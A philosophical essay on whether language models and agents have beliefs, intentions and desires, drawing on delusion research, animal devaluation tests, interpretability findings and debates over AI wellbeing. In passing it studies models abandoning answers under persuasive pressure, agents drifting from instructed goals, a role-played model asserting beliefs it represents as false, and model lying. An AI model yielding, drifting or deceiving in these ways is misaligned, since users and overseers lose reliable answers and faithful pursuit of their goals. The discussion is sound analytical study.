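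*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts Chalmers's reply to the objection that a thread is too scattered to be a real thing. He points out that an online shopping cart also runs on machines around the world, and we still think the cart exists. Beckmann and Butlin have a different objection. They think that a conversation has two minds, one after the other, if a new network takes over partway through, because the new network can't use the activations that the old one built up and has to reread the text and form its own.

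For dispositionalists, inconsistency across wordings matters even if the believer is a single conversation thread, because they care about what a believer *would* say. When researchers ask each version of a question in a new conversation, no thread contradicts itself, but a thread that answers "Canberra" to one wording would have answered "Sydney" to the other. A new thread is therefore as unsteady as the network. It may become steadier once it has given an answer. Slocum and colleagues found that when a model settled on a conclusion early in its written reasoning, it rarely reversed it.

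Whether the believer is the thread or the network matters more for persuasion. A thread that gives up its view after ten rounds has changed its mind, but the network's weights are the same, and it will probably take its original side again in a new conversation. The thread's apparent fickleness is therefore compatible with a very stable disposition in the network to start with one view and give it up under a certain kind of pressure.

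The beliefs might also belong to the character a model is playing. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, who might have accepted that light travels through an invisible "aether". With suitable instructions, the model always gave the character's name and background when asked who it was. But probes showed little change in which statements it represented as true.

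The same was true after the researchers trained it on 300 examples of a character's answers. When they had it assert one of the character's false beliefs and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," it stood by the belief only 14 per cent of the time. If the network is the believer, it seems to have gone on treating the aether as false while saying otherwise. The belief could instead be attributed to the character, Darwin, but he would then hold it with very little confidence.

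Keeling and Street, who think that characters can have beliefs, consider a similar case in which two friends play Dungeons and Dragons and one of them, Roberta, plays the Ruthless Queen. We don't need to suppose that the queen has a mind of her own, because Roberta's mind explains what the queen says. Keeling and Street think characters in chatbot conversations are different because they arise from how the user and the model interpret each other, but Llama's Darwin looks a lot like the queen.

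A more thorough kind of training, which included a written account of each character's outlook and had him practise describing himself, gave the characters a better claim to having beliefs of their own. They stood by their beliefs 62 per cent of the time and used them in later reasoning 70 per cent of the time. The probe readings also shifted further, though still not very far.

We may not have to attribute all of a model's apparent beliefs to the same believer. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes how a model's internal representations changed during conversations such as one in which it came to describe itself as a god. Its representations of general facts stayed roughly the same, but those for questions about the subject of the conversation reversed, so that the true answers looked false. One could say that the network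 believes the general facts and that only the thread, or the character, believes it is a god.

If an assistant gradually turns into a character that claims to be conscious, we could say that one believer has changed or that a second has replaced it. The railway worker Phineas Gage had a very different personality after an iron rod went through his head, but most of us think he was the same man. Beckmann and Butlin take seriously the view that a new character is a new mind, though they admit that it would start with a connection to its predecessor's memories. If we counted a new believer every time the answers changed, no believer would ever be inconsistent. To avoid this, they count only characters that are stable and recognisable in other conversations.

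### Comparison with people

Sharon's Capgras delusion affects her when she sees her mother but not when they talk on the phone. The model that used the false law of gravity in some tasks but rejected it in another was similarly inconsistent. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* points out that people with Capgras also tend not to work out what else would follow if they were right. The model did better than Sharon in this respect, because the false law affected its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

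The comparison with Sharon is weaker when a model changes its answer because a question is reworded. Sharon's two answers match two different experiences, since her mother's face probably feels wrong to her and her mother's voice doesn't. Rewording a question gives a model no comparable difference to respond to. Sharon's trouble is also mostly limited to her parents, and she can tell you what day it is however you ask, but in the rewording tests models changed their answers on many kinds of facts and sums.

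Ordinary people are inconsistent too, as Antonio is about God. People also give way in arguments to be polite, and keep their opinions to themselves. Llama may have done something similar when it spoke as Darwin, except that it gave up an opinion it didn't hold.

But Antonio remembers on Monday what he thought in church on Sunday. If a friend points out the conflict, he may be embarrassed and has some reason to make up his mind. An assistant can have thousands of conversations at once, and usually nothing said in one reaches the others, so it could give opposite answers for years without encountering the conflict. An agent that keeps notes is closer to Antonio, because it may find that it wrote the opposite last week. We could then see whether it ignores the old note, copies it, or checks which answer is right and corrects the other.

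## Whether models have intentions, and whether intention comes in degrees

An agent's notes can also record what it is going to do, such as "fix the login page, then run the tests". If the agent then does both, that alone doesn't show that it intended to, because a washing machine also goes through its programme in order and nobody thinks it has intentions.

### What intention adds to desire

On Bratman's account, intending to do something differs from wanting to do it because intending involves commitment. *A Preface Paradox for Intention* (Goldstein 2016) describes this commitment in terms of three dispositions. Someone who intends to fly to Canberra on Saturday is disposed to go when the day comes. Until then, she is disposed not to reconsider, although she might if her sister fell ill. She is also disposed to look for means, such as buying a ticket and finding someone to feed the cat.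 She comes to intend these steps too, and turns down invitations that would clash with the trip.

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, a review of a book by the philosopher Richard Holton, Ginet writes that both Bratman and Holton think creatures with limited minds need stable intentions to coordinate with others and with their own future selves. An agent that spends days on a program has a similar need, because the code it writes today has to fit the code it will write tomorrow.

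### Two plans for the same library books

Holton thinks some intentions are only partial. In his example, your library books are so overdue that you will lose your borrowing rights if you don't return or renew them today. The best plan is to drop them off on your way home from a seminar, but you know you may be lost in thought and cycle past. You could also renew them online once you get home, where you keep the password, but you would need your laptop. So you set off with the books and the laptop in your bag.

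You can't rationally have a full intention both to return the books and to renew them, because you know that doing one rules out the other. Yet your two plans are sensible, and as long as you have them, it would be irrational to leave the books or the laptop behind. Holton concludes that you partially intend each. On his definition, an intention is partial if you also have an alternative intention that serves the same end. He compares this with partial belief, in which you can rationally treat it as a live possibility both that something will happen and that it won't.

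Ginet thinks full intentions are enough if we describe them properly. You intend to return the books if you remember, and to renew them online if you forget. Archer, in *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, considers a similar proposal, that you fully intend to return the books and also intend to renew them if you don't. He objects that "renew them if you don't return them" is logically equivalent to "return or renew them". Returning the books as you intend would already satisfy that, so you would have no reason to pack the laptop.

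This objection isn't convincing, because intending to return the books doesn't guarantee that you will, and the laptop is there in case you don't. Archer suggests that you fully intend to *try* each plan. Bratman says much the same about a video-game player who aims at two targets knowing it is impossible to hit both.

Even if Holton is right that intentions can be partial, a partial intention isn't an in-between case of intending. When you have packed for two alternative plans, the status of each intention is clear. Each is partial because you also have another intention meant to achieve the same goal.

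### Resolutions that fade

For an in-between case, suppose Omar resolves on 1 January to swim every morning. By March he still pays for the pool and turns down breakfast invitations, but most mornings he switches off the alarm and goes back to sleep. He hasn't decided to stop. It seems wrong to say either that he intends to swim tomorrow or that he doesn't.

In *Degrees of Intention*, McGinn describes a stubborn intuition that intention can't come in degrees. We don't partly make up our minds, and it is hard to imagine what a lukewarm intention would feel like. That seems right about *deciding*, which Omar did wholeheartedly on 1 January, but his decision left him in a lasting state that can fade.

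Goldstein thinks intention comes in degrees, and proposes measuring them by how strongly someone has the three dispositions. We consider a range of ways things could go, and ask in what share of them the person would act, avoid reconsidering and look for means. The degree of intention is a weighted sum of the three shares. If Omar would swim in 30 per cent of cases, avoid reconsidering in 60 per cent and look for means in 90 per cent, and we weight these equally, he intends to swim to degree (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.9) ÷ 3, or 0.6.

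The measure helps with a puzzle about Susan, who is planning a trip to see 20 cathedrals but can afford tickets for only 19. She is sure that a strike or a closure will make her miss one, so she makes careful plans for all of them. She seems to intend each visit while also intending to skip at least one. Suppose she would miss exactly one cathedral however the trip went, and each was equally likely to be missed. She would then visit any given cathedral in 95 per cent of cases and all 20 in none. Judged only by her disposition to act, she strongly intends each visit but doesn't intend to visit all 20 at all.

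A single number also doesn't show how strong each disposition is. Someone who scored 0.6 on all three would have the same degree of intention as Omar, though Omar is much more disposed to prepare to swim than to swim. To decide whether to wait for him at the pool, we need the separate scores. Goldstein accepts that intention may involve more than these three dispositions, and that the weights are probably vague and depend on context.

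### Making the reward unwanted

We can ask Omar about his plans, but a rat can't tell us whether it presses a lever to get food or out of habit. Psychologists test this by making the food unwanted. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes the procedure. They first train a rat to press a lever for pellets. Then they give it pellets without the lever, followed by an injection that makes it sick, so it comes to dislike them. Finally, they let it press the lever again without delivering any pellets.

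If the rat now presses less than rats that had the pellets and the sickness on separate days, it was apparently pressing to get the pellets. If it presses just as much, even though it would refuse to eat the pellets, the pressing is a habit. Researchers withhold the pellets during the test because otherwise the rat could learn to stop just by tasting one. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson first reported the effect in 1981, in rats pressing for sugar pellets.

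Practice can turn an action into a habit, and Bouton reports that about 360 rewarded presses can be enough. Bouton's team also trained rats that could earn pellets only while a 30-second tone was playing. Even after 66 sessions and roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, these rats pressed less once they disliked the pellets, so their pressing had not become a habit. It did become one when the researchers arranged for every tone to bring at least one pellet, but not when only half the tones brought one. Bouton suggests that rats stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward is predictable.

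In 2008, Ulrike Klossek, James Russell and Anthony Dickinson adapted the test for children between 18 months and four years old. The children touched one picture on a screen to see clips from one cartoon, and another picture to see clips from a different one. The researchers then showed one of the cartoons repeatedly until it became less appealing. When the children were given the pictures again, this time without clips as a reward, those aged two to four touched the picture for the other cartoon significantly more often.

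The result depends on training in children too. In a later experiment with 42 children aged three and four, half could choose between the two pictures throughout their training, while the others saw only one picture at a time. Both groups saw about ten clips from each cartoon. In the test, the children who had been able to choose favoured the picture for the fresher cartoon, while the others touched both pictures about equally. Three-year-olds can act for a goal, so failing the test shows only that a particular action wasn't aimed at the reward.

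An animal can also pass this test for one action and not for another. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. Half the rats got the sickness injection straight afterwards. The others got it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. The next day, the first group did the final action less than the others but did the opening action just as often. In a second experiment, rats cut down on the opening action only if they had tasted the sugar water again after being sick.

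A person who saw both actions only as means to the sugar water would have given them up at the same time. Balleine and colleagues think the last action partly reflects a more automatic reaction to things close to the reward, while the first depends on the rat's experience of how good the reward is.

The devaluation test is therefore good evidence that an animal acts to get a result. But a rat could pass it just by wanting pellets and expecting the lever to produce them. Bratman thinks intention also involves having settled on a plan and being inclined to stick to it, and the rat needn't do either to pass.

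### States that set a task

Researchers can look for a plan inside a language model more directly. In 2023, Eric Todd and colleagues gave models lists of pairs such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", followed by a new word, so that the models had to work out the task from the examples. They averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over many such lists to get a single vector, which they called a *function vector*, for the task of finding opposites. When they added this vector to a model's activations while it processed a word without any examples, the model tended to write the word's opposite.

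Other function vectors trigger tasks such as translating into Spanish or naming a country's capital. Williams and Bayne point out that researchers can use these vectors to start or interrupt a task across a wide range of texts. They suggest the vectors have the direction of fit of an intention, like the shopper's list in Anscombe's example. If the vector for opposites is active and the model writes "warm" after "hot", the mistake is in what the model wrote.

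This is a reasonable comparison, but intentions aren't the only states with this direction of fit. Desires have it too, and so do simple goals. Chalmers says that a thermostat plausibly has the goal of making the temperature 70 degrees, although it may have no attitudes in the ordinary sense. He counts such goals as *generalized* propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind. A function vector also represents a general task rather than a particular result, so it seems closer to a setting than to a plan. All of this is compatible with Williams and Bayne's view, since they claim only that these states may play *some* of an intention's role in guiding action.

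### Choosing the rhyme first

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found something more like a plan in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Units that stood for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it wrote the first word of this line, which suggests that it didn't wait until the end to look for a rhyme.

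When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" unit at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added the idea of "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green". The state was therefore guiding the whole line towards its last word. The model still only predicted the next word at each step, but here it chose those words partly to suit one that came later.

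This is good evidence for the first of Goldstein's three dispositions. It is also some evidence for the search for means, because the model found words that led naturally to the ending. But "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". Someone who had picked an ending in order to rhyme should have noticed this and looked for another word. The model carried out the implanted plan even though doing so defeated the plan's apparent purpose, which was to rhyme. The researchers may have made the signal too strong for the model to override, so this doesn't show that the model never checks a plan against its purpose.

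It is also unclear whether the model intended either of the two candidate words. We could say that it partially intended to end with "rabbit" and partially intended to end with "habit", as Holton says about returning and renewing the books. But the library user has taken steps towards both plans. The model may only have been considering the two words, and someone who is still considering two options doesn't yet intend either.

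### Sticking to a plan

The model finishes the couplet within a few words, so we learn little from it about whether a model resists reconsidering. Agents provide more evidence. In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in their instructions and then put them in situations that favoured a competing one. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest test, but all the models drifted from their goals to some extent.

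An agent that drifts in this way can resemble Omar in March. The original goal is still in its instructions, and it may still do some of what the goal requires, but more and more of its actions serve something else. At some point, it may be wrong to say either that the agent intends to achieve the original goal or that it has given that goal up.

Staying on course is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks, because the agent could see its instructions throughout. A man who goes to the gym only because he reads a note on his fridge every morning may be following the note afresh each day. Researchers could test whether the agent had adopted the goal by removing the instruction once the work was under way and then offering a tempting alternative. The rhyme and function-vector experiments don't test this kind of persistence inside a model.

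Agents do much better at finding means. A coding agent can break a job into steps and replace a step that fails. Holton gives the example of a man with a fallen tree across his drive who plans to try a crowbar, then a chainsaw, then towing it with his car, and finally an expensive removal service. Agents often work in a similar way. But over long jobs, the clearest evidence comes from agents that write their plans down, and we don't know how much of the planning depends on the written text.

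We could test whether the model has a plan of its own by editing the plan in the agent's file. If someone secretly added "buy a trombone" to Sydney's shopping list, she would probably wonder who wrote it, because she has some idea of what she meant to buy and why. If a researcher added a pointless step to the agent's file and the agent carried it out without comment, the agent would be relying mostly on the file. If it noticed that the step didn't serve its goal, or still ran the tests after someone deleted the instruction to run them, we would have more reason to think the model had its own plan.

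A version of the devaluation test would also help. Suppose an agent has booked a flight, a hotel and a taxi for a meeting in Canberra, then learns that the meeting has moved online. If it booked all three in order to get its user to the meeting, it should treat all three as unnecessary without anyone listing them. If it cancelled the flight but kept confirming the taxi, it would be rather like the rats that gave up on the lever but kept pulling the chain.

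## Whether a graded answer explains anything

If the agent cancelled the flight to Canberra but kept confirming the taxi, someone who favours in-between answers could say that it partly intended to get its user to the meeting. A critic could reply that we already knew which booking it cancelled and which it kept, and that "partly" adds nothing. Other critics think that the standard for in-between answers is too loose, since even a thermometer might count as partly having beliefs, or that comparing models with children is a mistake.

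### Thermometers and chess programs

Butlin and Viebahn imagine a self-calibrating thermometer that has some of the features of assertion. That may be enough to make it a proto-asserter by Williams and Bayne's definition. If the thermometer half-asserts that the room is at 20 degrees, we learn little from being told that a chatbot half-asserts things too. Ofer Freiman and Boaz Miller's related notion of "quasi-testimony" does cover things this simple, including the date stamps on photographs.

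Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer can't defend or explain its readings. That puts it low on the scale but above zero. They also say that answering machines assert nothing, so they want the scale to have a zero point, but their definition doesn't supply one. They could require one feature, such as having states somewhat like beliefs. We would then need a lower limit for "somewhat like a belief".

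A chess program is the usual test case. We can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win and believes that moving its queen will help. Shevlin replies that its "beliefs" are confined to the game, whereas a language model's states cover almost everything people write about and combine to produce new conclusions. He thinks a category that included both people and chess programs would be too broad to explain much. But if programmers added draughts, then backgammon, then train times, there would be no obvious point at which the program started to have beliefs. Narrowness also seems the wrong reason to deny belief, because a woman who could think only about chess after a stroke could still believe that her queen was in danger.

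*What Might Machines Mean?* (Green and Michel, 2022) sets a more definite standard for belief. A machine meets it if its representations have the form of propositions, such as "The marble is in the bowl", and it treats them as showing how the world is. The machine must also be able to tell marbles from dice and kumquats, and to infer that a marble in the bowl is not in the cup. The thermometer clearly fails. The chess program is harder to judge, since it can work out that a bishop on one square isn't on another, but it may not represent this as a proposition. These conditions are meant to be enough for belief, so a machine that failed one of them might still have beliefs.

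Dennett's rule, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention in discussing thermometers, is probably the best lower limit available. Under this rule, we can credit something with beliefs only if doing so explains its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. Thermometers and thermostats fail this test, so they have no beliefs even in part. A strong chess program passes, because hardly anyone could predict its moves from its code, so defenders of in-between answers should accept that it has something slightly like beliefs about chess. The rule is vague, but it can still exclude clear cases, just as a day at minus ten is clearly not warm even though nobody can say exactly when a day becomes warm.

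### Is the dispute only about a word?

Suppose George says that sandals are shoes and Elaine says that they aren't, because shoes have closed toes. They disagree only about how to use the word "shoe." Clipp (2020), in *Delusions as Hetero-Dynamic Property Clusters*, argues that the debate over whether delusions are beliefs is largely of this kind. Clipp borrows a test from David Chalmers, which is to forbid the disputed word and see whether the two sides still disagree about anything. Lisa Bortolotti calls delusions beliefs, Gregory Currie calls them imaginings, and Richard Dub calls them acceptances. According to Clipp, they largely agree that people can't drop their delusions at will, that delusions respond badly to evidence, and that they often fail to guide action. If so, calling delusions "in between" would only give another name to something they already agree about.

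Clipp's verdict is a little too sweeping. Currie also claims that people with delusions have mistaken one of their own mental states for another, and Bortolotti doesn't need to make that claim.

The same test gives a mixed result for language models. Without the word "belief", Shanahan could still have said in 2022 that a bare model's inner workings can't be sensitive to truth, and Herrmann and Levinstein could still have taken seriously the hypothesis that they are. Raphaël Millière could still suspect that an agent would drop its goal if someone worded a message differently. But if Schwitzgebel and Shevlin agreed on everything a model does, and that it feels nothing, any remaining disagreement about whether it fully believes anything would be about how to use the word.

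Clipp also explains why the word "belief" is usually so useful. The features of an ordinary belief support each other, so we can infer some of them from the rest. If Lucy believes that an impostor has replaced her mother, we expect her to call the police, which we wouldn't expect if she only imagined it. With delusions, such inferences often fail. Fred, a man with Capgras delusion, once searched the streets for his wife, Wilma, and once urged the supposed impostor to come with him to report Wilma missing. At other times he flirted with the supposed impostor, or didn't seem to have the delusion at all. Another patient, DS, thought that his father was an impostor. When his father walked in and said that he was the real father and had sent the impostor to China, DS accepted this, but he went back to his delusion a week later.

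On some days Fred did most of what a believer would do, and on others very little. Listing the features of belief he shows, and how they come and go, is therefore more useful than saying he "half-believes it". From such a list we could predict that talking DS out of his delusion may not work for long, but not whether Fred will go out searching tomorrow. Clipp compares this sort of prediction to weather forecasting. The list only describes the changes until someone finds out what causes them.

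A profile of this kind is a good reply to the objection that in-between answers are uninformative. We could say "it somewhat believes it" of both a model given one of Slocum and colleagues' false claims in its instructions and a model trained on documents that assumed the claim was true. Their profiles let us predict that the first model is more likely to back down when challenged.

### Acts and states

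Philip Nickel wrote that the language systems of 2013 counted as speakers to a "limited" degree and, soon afterwards, to a "substantial" degree. Green and Michel object that neither phrase settles whether those systems could perform speech acts. They call promising, asserting, appointing and betting "qualitative rather than quantitative notions".

Their own answer is definite. They imagine a system that automatically posts fines to drivers whom its cameras catch speeding, and they doubt that it asserts anything. They also imagine RobotCop, which patrols the hard shoulder, asks drivers why they were speeding, and decides between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They argue that RobotCop makes real assertions on behalf of the police.

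But engineers could turn the first system into the second by small steps, gradually adding sensors and giving it more discretion. Green and Michel require a machine to have "sufficient internal complexity", which comes in degrees. So even if assertion is all or nothing, there may be no sharp line between machines that are capable of it and machines that aren't. Williams and Bayne say we should treat the *capacity* for assertion as graded. Similarly, a child's ability to swim improves gradually, even though each time she tries to cross the pool she either makes it or doesn't.

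All four of Green and Michel's examples are acts. It often matters whether someone has made a promise, because we need to know what he owes. Belief and intention are states that can fade without anyone doing anything, as Omar's intention to swim did. So the objection is weaker against in-between belief than against proto-assertion.

### Toddlers grow up

A toddler who says "zoo!" will be making full assertions within a few years. Sharon presumably had ordinary beliefs about her parents before her delusion, and she still has ordinary beliefs about most things. A model is neither growing up nor ill, so a critic could say that it only resembles a believer, the way a stick insect resembles a twig without being partly a twig.

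This is a good objection to relying on appearances. It is weaker if belief is defined by what it does, because a state that does some of what a belief does then shares part of what makes something a belief, whereas a stick insect only looks like a twig. Dogs also show that an in-between case needn't be immature or damaged, since Fido is a healthy adult.

The objection has more force on views that define belief by its function. Kengo Miyazono compares a delusion to a diseased heart, which is still a heart. On this view, even if Sharon's state and a model's had exactly the same effects, Sharon's could be a malfunctioning belief and the model's no belief. Clipp replies that we can recognise a diseased heart by where it is in the body, but we recognise attitudes mainly by what they do.

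The comparison can also mislead us about what to expect from a model. We can expect the gaps in a toddler's understanding to close as she gets older, and Sharon to be reliable about the date. Calling a model an in-between case does not by itself justify either expectation about the model.

### Seven cases compared

The table compares one apparent belief in each of seven cases. It summarizes the evidence and is not a measurement. Nobody has given all seven the same tests, and some entries are judgments based on examples.

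| Case | Responds to evidence | Reasons from it | Acts on it | Steady | Felt response | Range of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: the bone is in the yard | Yes, by sight and smell | A little | Yes | Probably | Probably | Modest |
| Toddler: she went to the zoo | Accepts some correction | A little | Sometimes | Uneven | Yes | Modest but growing |
| Capgras patient: her mother is an impostor | Poorly | Patchily | Sometimes | Comes and goes | Often not the expected one | Normal apart from the delusion |
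| Self-deceiver: her son is innocent | With a bias | Selectively | In part | In words more than in conduct | Yes, but uneasy | Normal |
| Chess program: the queen move wins | Yes, on the board | Very well | Yes, on the board | Yes | No reason to think so | One game |
| Assistant: Canberra is the capital | Yes, but may yield to pressure | Widely, with gaps | Mostly in words | Varies with wording | Unknown | Very wide |
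| Agent: the file is missing | Yes, and can check | Widely, with gaps | Yes | Not well tested | Unknown | Very wide |

The chess program does better than the toddler on evidence, reasoning, action and steadiness. If we just counted good entries, the program would come out closer to believing something than the toddler. Most of us would give more weight to feeling, or to the range of things she can think about. How much weight each column deserves depends on what we take belief to be, and adding more entries would not settle that.

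The rows are still useful for prediction. The patient and the assistant may both be in-between cases, but a good argument will probably have little lasting effect on the patient, while a bad one might change the assistant's answer.

### If desires can be partial

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if AI agents have desires, some of them may have *wellbeing*, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. On one popular theory, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. So if the party planner in Smallville only partly wants its party to succeed, we might think a failed party would harm it only a little.

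If a state has only some of the features of a desire, frustrating it doesn't necessarily cause a proportionate loss of wellbeing. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that losing a party would reduce a person's wellbeing by 10 units. If the planner has a 30 per cent chance of having a full desire and otherwise has none, the expected loss is 0.3 × 10, or 3 units. But if we know that the planner's state has 30 per cent of the features of a desire, the loss might be 3, 10 or nothing, depending on whether the missing features are the ones that matter for wellbeing.

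Warren Quinn imagined being in a strange state that made him turn on a radio whenever he saw that one was off. It is hard to see how turning on the radios would make his life better. Chris Heathwood therefore thinks that satisfying a desire is good for you only if you are genuinely attracted to what you want. If attraction has to be felt, an agent without feelings could have nearly everything else that desire involves and still gain nothing from getting what it wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that attraction might instead consist in reasoning towards one's basic goals, which an agent could do without feeling anything.

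They also reject the view that only conscious beings can have wellbeing. They imagine a being that behaves just like a human but experiences nothing, and then give it a single, unchanging experience of a white field. If satisfying its desires did it no good before, the white field would hardly change that. This is a good argument against a requirement that any conscious experience would meet, but someone could still hold that only felt desires count toward wellbeing.

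Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommend extreme caution. It would be wrong to press a button that won you ten dollars but tortured the person in a video, even if there was only a 10 per cent chance that the person was real and not a dummy. They think it reasonable to be at least 10 per cent confident that some AI systems have wellbeing. But in the video case you don't know whether the person is real, whereas with an in-between desire you might know all the facts and still have to decide how much the desire should count.

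The example of Clipp's sandals suggests how to approach that decision. If a friend doesn't allow shoes in her house, it matters whether sandals count as shoes, and Elaine would do better to ask what her friend objects to than to consult a dictionary. Similarly, if we wanted to protect beings that have desires, we would first have to say whether we cared about their feelings, their plans or something else.

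### Trusting what a model says

When a travel agent tells you that a museum is open on Mondays, you assume she believes it, so you expect her to give the same answer tomorrow, rely on it in planning your trip, and correct it if she learns it is wrong. An AI assistant might do some of these things and not others, so it makes sense to check for the behavior you are depending on. If you only need the right opening hours, its record on similar questions matters more than whether it has beliefs.

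Whether a model has something like beliefs matters more when we suspect it of lying, since a liar says what she doesn't believe. Shevlin expects courts and regulators to face questions about whether a model has deliberately deceived someone. He thinks they could look for stable patterns of behaviour without first settling what a mind is, though such patterns might not justify the fuller trust we place in people who are morally responsible for what they say. He also suggests that designers could reasonably let models say that they believe or want things, but not that they have emotions or bodily sensations. But even "I believe" would be misleading if the model's answer changed whenever someone reworded the question.

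Someone also has to be responsible when a machine says something false. Green and Michel imagine programming RobotCop so that, a quarter of the time, it tells drivers who dispute a charge that its radar caught them speeding, whether or not it did. RobotCop speaks for the police, so the drivers would at least know where to complain. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that chatbots leave a more personal gap, because the commitments people make when they speak are between particular people. If an assistant wrongly tells you that the museum is open, the company might refund your ticket, but perhaps nobody gave you their word. Calling the assistant a proto-asserter doesn't fill that gap, since a toddler is also a proto-asserter and you couldn't hold her to her word.
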